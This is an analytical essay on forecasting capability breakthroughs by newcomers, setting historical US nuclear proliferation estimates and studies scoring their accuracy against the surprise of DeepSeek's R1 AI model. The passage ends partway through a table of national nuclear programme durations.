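# Forecasting capability breakthroughs by newcomers: the nuclear record and AI

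## What is being forecast, and what counts as a newcomer

Forecasting a capability breakthrough means judging whether, and when, a state, company or laboratory will do something it has never done before. Intelligence agencies have had to make such forecasts about nuclear weapons since 1945, and governments, investors and rival companies now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). In each field, one surprise has shaped the debate about how accurate these forecasts are.

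On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. US analysts had for some years named mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr (2009) shows from declassified records that they repeated that date in a paper three weeks after the explosion, three days before President Truman announced the test to the public.

The AI surprise came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, for anyone to download. DeepSeek (2025) reports that R1 performed on par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. On 27 January investors sold technology shares so heavily that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee) reports this as a record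 one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

### Whether, success and when

"This country will have a bomb by 1960" looks like one forecast, but it contains three. The country has to try, it has to succeed, and it has to finish by 1960. The probabilities multiply:

P(bomb by 1960) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries) × P(it finishes by 1960, if it succeeds)

History gives rough values for the first two terms. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. About 55 percent of the explorers therefore tried, and about 59 percent of those that tried succeeded, which gives a product of 32 percent. Neither fraction measures when countries tried or succeeded.

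Two forecasters can give a country the same chance of building a bomb by a certain date for different reasons. Suppose one is 90 percent sure that the country will try and 90 percent sure that it has the ability, but gives it only a 10 percent chance of finishing in time. The other thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the country will try, but is 90 percent sure of its ability and 90 percent sure that it would finish in time. Both forecasts come to about 8 percent. If the country does build a bomb by that date, the two forecasts will look equally bad, though the first forecaster misjudged the schedule and the second misjudged whether the country would try. Better knowledge of the country's factories might have helped the first forecaster but would have done little for the second.

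Americans mainly misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin writes that after 1945 it was the only state that could plausibly have had both the motive and the resources to build one. A few people thought it would never succeed, but most of the argument was over how many years it would take. With Israel, American analysts missed the attempt itself. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) recounts that Israel began building a secret reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in early 1958, and that the US government recognised the project only in the last months of 1960.

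Recognising that a country was trying to build a weapon did not settle other questions about its programme. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, report that in December 1960 a US intelligence committee correctly concluded that Israel's Dimona site was for weapons and would include a plant for extracting plutonium. Every later American assessment they know of left open whether it would have such a plant, until the late 1960s.

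DeepSeek was openly trying to build competitive AI, so the surprise was that it succeeded. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) calls its arrival a shock to US policymakers because it overturned an assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. The paper groups DeepSeek with other cases in which observers had expected the opposite of what happened. One is the 2002 US estimate that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. There the surprise came from overestimating an actor, since American forces found no such programmes.

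It is sometimes impossible to find out whether an actor will try to acquire a capability, because the actor has not yet decided. In the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, Miller quotes the historian Jeffrey Richelson on India, where for years not even the government knew whether the country would join the nuclear club. Satellite photographs of buildings could not settle the question while India remained undecided.

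Forecasts of dates have a different problem, which is vagueness about the event being forecast. Many Americans in the late 1940s said that the Soviet Union was "five years" from the bomb. Gordin points out that they could have meant five years until the Soviets learned the basic facts, had a working reactor, conducted a first test, built a stockpile or had a bomber able to reach the United States. Few specified which, so some said five years in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without feeling that they had been wrong.

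Even a dated estimate can leave room for dispute. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent to Truman in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. After the Soviet test, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the estimate was off by a few months. The error was about ten months measured from the earliest date, but almost four years measured from the most probable date, which the committee's chairman read aloud at the same hearing.

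### What a bomb needs and what an AI model needs

Most of the time in a nuclear programme goes into producing the explosive material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the form useful for a bomb, and raising that share, called enrichment, takes a large industrial plant. To make plutonium, a country runs a reactor, which turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and then extracts the plutonium in a separate chemical works called a reprocessing plant. Some reactors also need heavy water, a rare form of water that lets them run on unenriched uranium, so intelligence officers take an interest when a country quietly buys twenty tons of it. Reactors also have civilian uses, so a reactor alone does not show that its owner wants a bomb.

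The United States and its partners took three and a half years to build the first bombs, and Gordin notes that no country since has been faster. Physicists tended to think the secret lay in the physics, while General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the American project, thought it lay in the industry. Groves was right about what held the Soviet Union back, since the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed its programme most. But he was badly wrong about how long the Soviet government would take to overcome these problems.

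An AI model of the kind that DeepSeek and OpenAI build is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training as they process huge quantities of text and other data. How capable the model becomes depends on compute (the amount of calculation, and so the number and quality of chips), data, and algorithms, the methods developers use to turn compute and data into ability. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and the lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to it, while others release open-weight models, such as R1, whose weights anyone can download and run.

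In October 2022 the US government began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The policy rests on a bottleneck assumption, the belief that a newcomer cannot advance without a scarce input that others control. Forecasters now focus on compute, as analysts in the 1940s focused on uranium ore, because they can count it. But no country can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a laboratory short of chips can make up some of the difference with better algorithms.

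### Who is a newcomer

A newcomer is an actor that has not yet shown a given capability, whatever it has done in other fields, so the label depends on the capability and the date. The United States was a newcomer to the atomic bomb until July 1945.

How a forecaster can assess a newcomer depends on its track record. If it has none, the forecaster can only go on the experience of comparable actors. Far more often, the newcomer has a record in a related field, and the forecaster has to judge how relevant it is. Sometimes the newcomer has already left evidence of the capability, or of its effort to get it, that forecasters did not read or did not understand. Only in this last case could better reading alone have prevented the mistake.

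The Soviet Union in 1945 had a record in a nearby field. Its Academy of Sciences had set up a committee on uranium in April 1940, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. The German invasion stopped the work in 1941, and when Soviet physicists resumed it after the battle of Stalingrad, they worked on a laboratory scale and had no atomic industry. American physicists and Groves each judged Soviet prospects mainly by the field they knew best. The physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war thought them as able to solve the problem as the scientists at Los Alamos had been. Groves had a poor opinion of Soviet science and engineering and a worse one of the Soviet economy.

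After 1945, Soviet secrecy made the record harder to update. Steury (2005) explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that open discussion of atomic matters had ended when the war broke out, so analysts had to judge Soviet nuclear physics by what they knew of it from before the war.

Israel in 1958 was a newcomer by any definition. It had no working reactor, though it was building a very small research reactor bought from an American company under a US programme for peaceful atomic energy. In October 1957 it had also signed a secret agreement with France for the much larger Dimona reactor. The Americans got a hint of this in April 1958, when David Bergmann, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, told a US diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor. American intelligence assumed he meant the small one.

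The official post-mortem of January 1961, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, confirmed that some parts of the intelligence community had revealing information "as early as April 1958". The reviewers blamed the failure to connect existing reports more than a lack of reports. But they were looking for clues to something they already knew was there. At the time, Bergmann's remark was ambiguous and consistent with the small American reactor. It was also a clue to what Israel wanted, but only weak evidence of whether Israel could do it.

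DeepSeek in 2024 is hard to classify. It released a preview of R1 in November, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An earlier item, *Reasoning Revealed*, rated the preview about level with OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests of mathematics and problem-solving, and reported that DeepSeek had promised to release R1 openly. R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3-Base, according to the technical paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

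DeepSeek stopped being a newcomer in November 2024 if the capability is "a reasoning model about as good as o1-preview", but not until 20 January 2025 if it is "a match for the full o1". The January shock therefore came partly from missing published news and partly from failing to forecast. The shares probably differed between specialists, who could follow such previews, and the investors who sold Nvidia.

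All three actors had some prior record. But they are famous, and an unknown actor that tried and failed would not have become famous, so these cases cannot show how often unknown actors achieve breakthroughs.

### Estimates and how to score them

An intelligence estimate is a finished judgment that draws on what all of a government's intelligence agencies know, rather than a report of a single fact. In the United States, the formal version since 1950 has been the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which the agencies agree on, with dissents in footnotes. A Special NIE answers one urgent question, and the agencies produced one on Dimona in December 1960.

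Intelligence estimates mostly express likelihood in words. According to Abbot Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a CIA article from the end of the 1960s, "probable" meant a chance of about 60 or 65 percent, while "possible" meant only that something could not be ruled out. Smith had once tried to score the whole series of estimates, which he thought contained at least 25,000 judgments, but gave up. Many judgments were impossible to check, and most were so easy that a high score would have meant little. Senior readers also ignored the qualifications. A September 1962 estimate discussed at length whether the Soviet Union might put missiles in Cuba, without stating outright that it probably would not, but Robert Kennedy remembered it as an unqualified denial. Smith produced estimates himself and admitted that his good opinion of them might be biased, but his objections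 to scoring them hold even if the estimates were poor. Accuracy is also only one of the tests that agencies apply. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, lists two more, which are whether the analysts followed professional standards and whether their work made a difference to a decision-maker.

Numerical forecasts can be scored, but not one at a time. A general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses it may have judged badly or had bad luck. Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that the standard remedy is to evaluate many such judgments together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

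Suppose that an analyst in 1948 had given the Soviet Union a 10 percent chance of testing a bomb by the end of 1949. The test happened, so her Brier score, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Suppose instead that she made ten forecasts of 10 percent about ten different countries, and that one of the ten events occurred. Her average is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, the best possible for anyone who gives all ten the same probability. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. But a colleague who says "no" ten times gets 0.10, almost as good as hers, without having thought about any of the countries. When events are rare, a low score is easy to get, so it is meaningful only when compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

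Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, graded close to 200 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. Smith had thought such grading impossible for the whole series. Miller first had to set aside about a fifth of the judgments he found, because they used words such as "could" or "might" that no outcome can contradict. Using Bleek's dates for who sought the bomb and when, the *Online Appendix* reports a Brier score of 0.381 for 1957–58 and 0.147 for 1960–66. Saying 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the first result. Both scores measure forecasts of whether a country would seek the bomb, not how soon a country already seeking it would succeed, which is the kind of question analysts got wrong in 1949.

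## How often forecasters have missed or overrated newcomers

If forecasters habitually underrated newcomers, any large set of their forecasts would contain more false negatives than false positives. Several researchers have compiled such sets for nuclear weapons and compared them with what happened. They disagree about which kind of error was more common, and much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher chose to score.

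### American estimates, 1957 to 1966

Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* covers 199 testable judgments, usually about the next ten years. He counted a judgment as correct if analysts put the odds that a country would seek the bomb above even and it did, or below even and it did not. By that test, close to 80 percent were correct.

The analysts' accuracy rose abruptly, from 38.9 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 91.7 percent in 1960. Miller's *Online Appendix* gives separate percentages for predictions that a country would seek the bomb and predictions that it would not, so readers can work out how many errors of each kind the analysts made.

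| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 | 135 |
| False positives | 18 | 8 |
| False negatives | 4 | 13 |

In the first two years, American analysts overrated newcomers more than four times as often as they underrated them. From 1960 they underrated them more often, by 13 errors to 8. The balance shifted because analysts largely stopped seeing bomb programmes in countries that had none. False positives fell from 42 percent of all judgments to 5 percent, while false negatives barely changed, going from 9 percent to 8 percent. Whether American intelligence appears to have badly overrated newcomers or slightly underrated them therefore depends on whether the count starts in 1957 or 1960.

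In 1957–58 the analysts did worse than they would have by answering "no" for every country. They were right 49 percent of the time, and always answering "no" would have made them right 58 percent of the time. From 1960 they were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if they had always answered "no".

Miller also checked calibration, or whether things that forecasters call 75 percent likely happen about 75 percent of the time. In 1957–58 the analysts treated 14 things as certain, and only 43 percent of them came true. The 17 things they rated at 75 percent came true 35 percent of the time. In 1960–66 those rates were 94 percent and 76 percent, which is close to ideal. But of the 35 things to which the analysts gave no chance in that period, three happened, or about 9 percent. So even good forecasters were too quick to rule things out, although they were right to think most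 of them unlikely.

Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany account for at least 14 of the 18 early false positives. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly predicted at least twice that each of these countries would seek the bomb, but they judged them much more accurately in the 1960s. All seven were prosperous industrial democracies that could have built a bomb or come close.

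Four possible explanations for the analysts' improvement do not fit the evidence. The mix of countries did not change enough to explain it, since the improvement remains when Miller compares each country only with itself. The United States began flying its Corona reconnaissance satellites in 1959, but it pointed them at the nuclear sites of China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, whereas the estimates improved most for American allies in Europe and for Japan. President Kennedy made the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority, but he took office in 1961, after the improvement. The analysts also did not protect themselves by becoming vaguer, since the share of judgments too vague to score fell from 25 percent in 1957 to about 15 percent in 1966.

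Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, partly by ruling out other explanations and partly by looking more closely at individual cases. In the 1950s, for example, analysts overrated Japan's interest in the bomb. From 1960 they recognised that cost held it back, and later that it could keep the option open without starting a weapons programme. Historians have since largely confirmed that reasoning, although the analysts gave too much weight to Japanese public opposition.

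The improvement also lasted. Miller scored a 1974 estimate the same way and found 89 percent of its judgments correct. He could not extend the comparison to estimates from 1982 and 1985 because by then the agencies were forecasting five years ahead instead of ten.

The analysts judged intentions better than dates. When they gave a time frame narrower than the usual ten years, their judgments were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, other things being equal. The Soviet case fits this pattern. The pattern also means that the overall score of nearly 80 percent is partly due to long time frames.

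### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Outside forecasters are a useful comparison for intelligence officers because they lack the officers' secrets and institutional habits. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back in 2022 to forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They counted as experts the four people in the first group and eleven in the second who had worked professionally on nuclear weapons.

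Each group considered 21 candidates, mostly countries such as Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Brazil, but also a terrorist group. They estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Both groups had judged Pakistan and North Korea, but only the first had judged India, so the event happened in 5 of 42 cases over 25 years, a base rate of 12 percent.

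The experts did well, with an average Brier score of 0.03 against 0.06 for the non-experts. A forecaster who knew the base rates in advance and gave every candidate the same probability would have scored 0.07. One expert wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and its first test came nine years later.

On average, the forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Their probabilities were about 2 percentage points too high overall and 6 points too high over 25 years, with no detectable bias at 10 years. The experts exaggerated less than the non-experts, although Tetlock and his co-workers had suspected that experts would exaggerate the danger to make their own subject seem important.

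The researchers then sorted the forecasts into those above and those below 50 percent, excluding those at exactly 50 percent. Experts' forecasts above 50 percent were wrong 23 percent of the time (15 of 66), and non-experts' were wrong 45 percent of the time (37 of 83). Below 50 percent, experts were wrong 2 percent of the time (18 of 792) and non-experts 4 percent (65 of 1,711). A "yes" forecast was therefore far less reliable than a "no". Yet there were more false negatives (83) than false positives (52).

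The same forecasters overestimated proliferation on average but made more errors of underestimation than of overestimation. For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty countries a 10 percent chance of getting the bomb and gives Pakistan 40 percent. Together these forecasts imply 2.4 new nuclear powers. If only Pakistan gets the bomb, her total is more than double the actual number. But if we count only which side of 50 percent each forecast was on, she was right about the twenty and wrong about Pakistan, so her one error is a false negative. Whether forecasters underrate newcomers can therefore depend on which of these two measures is used.

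Tetlock and colleagues point out most of the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could not choose a probability between zero and 10 percent, which matters a great deal for rare events. The researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. India had exploded its first device in 1974 and was hardly a newcomer in 1988, so only Pakistan and North Korea were true newcomers.

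### Why other researchers reached different answers

Alexander Bollfrass, who compared American, British, and West and East German intelligence during the Cold War, provides the best evidence that forecasters underrate newcomers. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website for the public, he reported that underestimates of nuclear programmes had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He treated the 2003 exaggeration of Iraq's weapons as a major exception.

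In the same article he reported that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. If the ten-to-one ratio holds for the Americans and the British, at most about nine in a hundred of their estimates were too low and one was too high.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found almost the reverse. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that led to a 2014 journal article, they examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted a nuclear weapon. They concluded that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. They blamed mainly the influence of policy and, to a lesser extent, culture and the way the agencies worked. In a later article, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, Bollfrass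 acknowledges that their work and a study by Jonas Schneider both found that American forecasts tended to overestimate nuclear programmes.

Miller's and Bollfrass's findings conflict partly because the two researchers counted different things as errors. Miller scored judgments about whether countries intended to build a bomb. A country that never wanted one can produce a false positive in his data but never a false negative, and the early estimates focused on such countries. West Germany and Japan alone account for 40 of his 199 judgments, while Pakistan accounts for two and South Africa three. Bollfrass's ratio concerns the progress of nuclear programmes. He points out that Pakistan and North Korea made no secret of wanting the bomb, but American intelligence still underestimated their ability to build it.

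Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, describes how in 1966 American agencies named South Africa among the countries most likely to want nuclear weapons, but thought it would need "substantial outside help" to get them. South Africa went on to build six. The estimate was right about its motives but too low on its ability, so whether it counts as a miss depends on which is scored.

The starting date also matters. Most of Miller's false positives come from 1957 and 1958, so Bollfrass's ratio, which starts in the 1960s, leaves them out. Miller's own errors for 1960–66 also lean towards false negatives, but only by 13 to 8, far below ten to one.

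Careful readers could score some forecasts differently. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested a device five years and four months later. Bollfrass notes that the forecast was literally correct, but it would have been a poor guide for a minister. An American estimate of October 1964 gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, and put its potential arsenal at about a dozen by 1970. India drifted towards a weapons option in the 1960s, but did not have such an arsenal for another two decades. The estimate was therefore either good or far too high, depending on whether one scores the predicted decision or the projected arsenal.

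In the same article, Bollfrass counted only complete analyses that a whole agency or government body had produced for senior decision-makers, leaving out the much larger mass of routine reports. In American, British and West German work on India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, he found that clear overestimates were a minority. They occurred most often when analysts believed that a country was in an arms race with a neighbour. All three governments usually described existing facilities accurately, with exceptions such as Argentina's secret uranium enrichment plant. They had much more trouble judging what a government intended to do next, and extra information about intentions did not reliably help.

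Miller's results depend little on how one defines having sought the bomb. When he repeated the scoring with Bleek's list of countries instead of the one he used for his main results, the overall share of correct judgments fell only slightly, to 75 percent.

These differences do not explain why Bollfrass's findings conflict with those of Montgomery and Mount. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states thought to have tried to build a bomb, so the overestimates they found cannot all come from countries such as Canada that had no weapons programme. Like Bollfrass, they were assessing estimates of how far real programmes had advanced. They may have reached a different answer because they included earlier years, covered only 16 states, or gave weight to whole programmes where Bollfrass counted individual estimates. To settle the matter, someone would have to score both sets of documents by the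 same rules. For now, the evidence that analysts once overestimated how many countries would try to build a bomb is stronger than the evidence about how they judged the speed of those that did.

### McNamara's table and Kennedy's warning

In the most famous overestimate, President Kennedy warned on 21 March 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Bleek's count, ten states have ever acquired deliverable weapons.

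According to Lavoy, Kennedy relied on a secret memorandum that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him on 12 February. McNamara thought that eight new states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many more could follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of what it had been. Four countries already had the bomb, so eight more would have made only twelve. Kennedy's range evidently included some of the states that could follow later.

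McNamara attached a table of 19 countries, including France, which had already tested a nuclear weapon. He estimated the number of years to a first test for ten of the others, and in a separate column he rated how strongly each country wanted the bomb.

| Country | Years to first test | Motivation, according to McNamara | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | First test October 1964 |
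| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | First weapons about 1967, never declared |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No bomb |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | First test May 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No bomb |
| Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No bomb |
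| Brazil | Over 10 | Low | No bomb |

He wrote "unclear" for Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Australia and Norway, and for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland he noted that the Soviet Union forbade it.

Read as a forecast, the table is poor. It implied that eight countries would test a bomb by February 1969, but only China had done so, eight months late. Israel had weapons by then but had not announced a test. The other six were false positives at that date, though India tested a bomb five years later.

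But McNamara was probably estimating how long each of the eight countries would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not forecasting that all eight would build one. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate from June of that year, has a table with exactly the same intervals for Canada, Israel, Sweden, West Germany, India, Italy and Japan. In that table, which is in the fuller text the agency released in 2026, each interval is the number of years "after decision", meaning after the government has chosen to go ahead. The match across all seven countries makes it likely that McNamara's figures carried the same assumption.

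On that reading, no one can check the figures for Canada, Italy or Japan, because those governments never made the decision. The figure for India can be partly checked. India restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested one in 1974, so it took two years instead of four or five. That does not show that McNamara was wrong, since the agencies had warned that a country deciding later might need less time because its civilian industry would have advanced.

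McNamara's column on motivation was a better forecast than his dates. Of the eight countries he thought able to test within six years, he rated China and Israel the most motivated, and they were the first two to get the bomb. He thought India's choice depended on China, and India did move towards a weapons option after China's test. Egypt wanted the bomb but could not make it, and Lavoy recounts that President Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons and got none. West Germany was McNamara's clearest mistake. A reader who looked only at the dates would have worried most about China, then Canada.

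American agencies also struggled to weigh capability against intention. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* reproduces a table from September 1961 in which analysts graded countries on their uranium, research, nuclear power and industry. Canada got the top grade on everything except nuclear power, where it got the middle grade. Israel had no uranium of its own and only a potential power programme, yet it built a bomb and Canada did not. Capability is easier to observe than intention, and most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to, so forecasters who rely on capability will tend to name too many countries.

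In June 1963 US intelligence agencies judged that only China had actually started a nuclear weapons programme and that Israel would probably attempt one unless outside pressure stopped it. They thought the other six countries they assessed were keeping their programmes peaceful, and they expected Japan not to start a weapons programme at any point in the decade. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* quotes their general conclusion that "there will not be a widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons" over the next ten years. This judgment was more accurate than the alarming number Kennedy had given at a press conference three months earlier, but it stayed secret.

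The 1963 estimate also erred in the other direction, by leaving South Africa off its list of eight capable countries. The names were still censored when Lavoy wrote, and he assumed they were the same eight that McNamara expected. The fuller text shows that the agencies listed Canada and Italy where McNamara had Australia and South Africa. Of those four, only South Africa went on to build a bomb.

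Kennedy's warning is also hard to score because he was trying to prevent what he predicted. His administration pursued a test ban partly to make new weapons programmes costlier and less respectable. Under his successor, Lyndon Johnson, the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* argued that a major American effort "has promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread of nuclear weapons. Lavoy credits this change of priorities with slowing proliferation considerably. If he is right, Kennedy's forecast may have helped to prevent what it predicted, and it would be unfair to count it as a plain error.

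Policy cannot fully explain this, though. In June 1963, before the test ban existed, the agencies thought that only time and "self-imposed restraints" were keeping most of these countries from a bomb, and they attributed the restraint to cost, public opposition and the lack of a strong reason to go ahead. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that experts have misread this history because the word "proliferation" suggests something that multiplies by its own momentum, a picture he says most of them accepted without question. Kennedy's range fits that picture well, as does McNamara's expectation that many more countries would get bombs as they became cheaper.

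The president also said only that these states "might" obtain weapons, so Miller's rules would exclude his forecast, the best-known overestimate in nuclear forecasting.

### Why people remember the misses

Governments hold inquiries when forecasts fail, but a correct report that a country is not building a bomb gives them nothing to investigate. Bollfrass writes in Good Authority that legislators and journalists expose failures and have less reason to publicise routine competence. He adds that scholars tend to study and generalise from spectacular cases such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

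A forecast can also be mostly right and still be remembered as a failure. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* reports that American agencies had accurately projected the broad course of North Korea's programme for decades, but did not foresee how fast it would advance in 2017. Current and former officials ranked that miss among the most significant American intelligence failures. They may have been right, since a government preparing for a threat needs to know when it will arrive as well as how it will develop.

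Selective memory can lead people to overstate how often forecasters have failed. An article from the Jewish Policy Center claims that American intelligence has "not once" accurately predicted when a hostile state would go nuclear, but China is a counterexample. In June 1963 the agencies wrote that a first Chinese test was possible by early 1964 but more likely in late 1964 or beyond, and China tested in October 1964. The words "or beyond" made the forecast loose, and the agencies wrongly expected China to use plutonium instead of uranium, but the test came in the period they thought more likely.

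False positives are easier to forget than misses because usually nothing happens. Canada had not tested a bomb by 1965, for example, and that made no headlines. People do remember the false positive on Iraq, because the 2003 war followed. Michael Krepon, a founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, writes in *Failures of Intelligence* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) that analysts also find good news hard to predict. If an analyst wrongly forecasts that a hostile government will change course, colleagues may think her naive, so it is safer to predict more of the same. One result is that agencies go on reporting weapons programmes that have stopped.

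Figures published by Tetlock and colleagues show the size of the distortion. Non-experts who put the chance of a new nuclear power below even were wrong only 4 percent of the time. But if we look only at the events that took place, as people do after a surprise, non-experts had put the chance below even in 65 of 160 forecasts, or 41 percent. Experts had done so in 18 of 75, or 24 percent. Someone who studies only the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests will therefore find that forecasters often missed them, and will overlook the far larger number of countries that forecasters correctly expected not to become nuclear powers.

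## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Forecasters who expected most countries not to build a bomb were usually right, and many of them needed no special knowledge. They could reason that a country had never tested a nuclear weapon and therefore probably would not test one soon. In July 1949 the same reasoning applied to the Soviet Union, and it failed within weeks. The argument has three premises:

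1. The actor has not done this in any of the years in which people have been watching it.
2. Each of those years was a real opportunity, so an actor likely to do it would probably have done it by now.
3. The coming years will be much like the past ones.

All three conditions hold for Iceland. Its government could have started a weapons programme in any year since 1945 but never did, and nothing suggests that its policy is about to change. The Soviet Union had never tested a bomb before 1949 either, but its earlier years without a test were not real opportunities. However able its physicists were, it could not have exploded a bomb in 1946 because it did not yet have the plants to make plutonium. By 1949 it had them, so its situation was very different from that in 1946.

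Expecting the future to resemble the past usually works. Bobby W. (2019) writes in *The Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, that analysts are very good at extending existing trends, and that this success makes them too confident that things will go on as before. In 1983 a panel that CIA director William Casey had set up to study judgments made before major surprises blamed errors on a "prejudice toward continuity". But the panel looked only at cases in which continuity had broken, so it could not say how often analysts had been right to expect it.

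A forecaster also cannot tell from a record of zero whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, faced this problem with terrorist attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001. According to Aftergood (2009), in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, the panel concluded that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have not occurred, but thought it might help to assume that such events are correlated with more common ones, which researchers can model. Forecasters of a first bomb can also use evidence from other countries, but they have to decide which countries are comparable.

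### Which countries to count

Tetlock and colleagues found five new declared nuclear powers in 42 cases over 25 years, a rate of 12 percent. They included countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly build a bomb, and left out places like Iceland and Fiji. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries in both 1988 and 1997, the same five events would have come from about 400 cases, a rate of about 1 percent.

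The 12 percent partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers chose subjects in which 5 to 25 percent of cases changed over long periods. The five events also involved only three countries.

Bleek's data give much higher rates for countries that had taken steps towards a bomb.

| Reference class | Cases | New nuclear powers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, counted in 1988 and 1997 | About 400 | 5 | About 1 percent in 25 years |
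| Plausible candidates, counted in 1988 and 1997 | 42 | 5 | 12 percent in 25 years |
| Countries that at least explored a programme | 31 | 10 | 32 percent, with no time limit |
| Countries that launched a programme | 17 | 10 | 59 percent, with no time limit |

A forecaster could quote any of these as "the base rate" for the same country. The choice of base rate matters just as much in forecasting wars. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, calls the yearly rate of war between any two countries "almost useless", because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. Among international crises since 1945, 17 percent reached full-scale war and about another quarter led to serious clashes. Crises that began with violence led to serious clashes or wars 61 percent of the time. The figure was 19 percent for crises that began with a show of force or a mobilisation, so an analyst watching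 troops gather at a border should start from that rate.

The narrowest class is not always the best one, because it may contain too few cases to give a reliable rate and the forecaster has to know that the country belongs in it. A decision to build a bomb is usually secret, so it is harder to see than troops at a border. In 1959 American analysts did not know that Israel had started a programme, so they could not have used the 59 percent rate.

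### How long nuclear programmes take

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, lists 17 countries that decided to pursue a bomb and how many years after that decision each one succeeded or gave up. His list differs slightly from Bleek's because he made his own judgments on some doubtful cases.

| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
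| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success |
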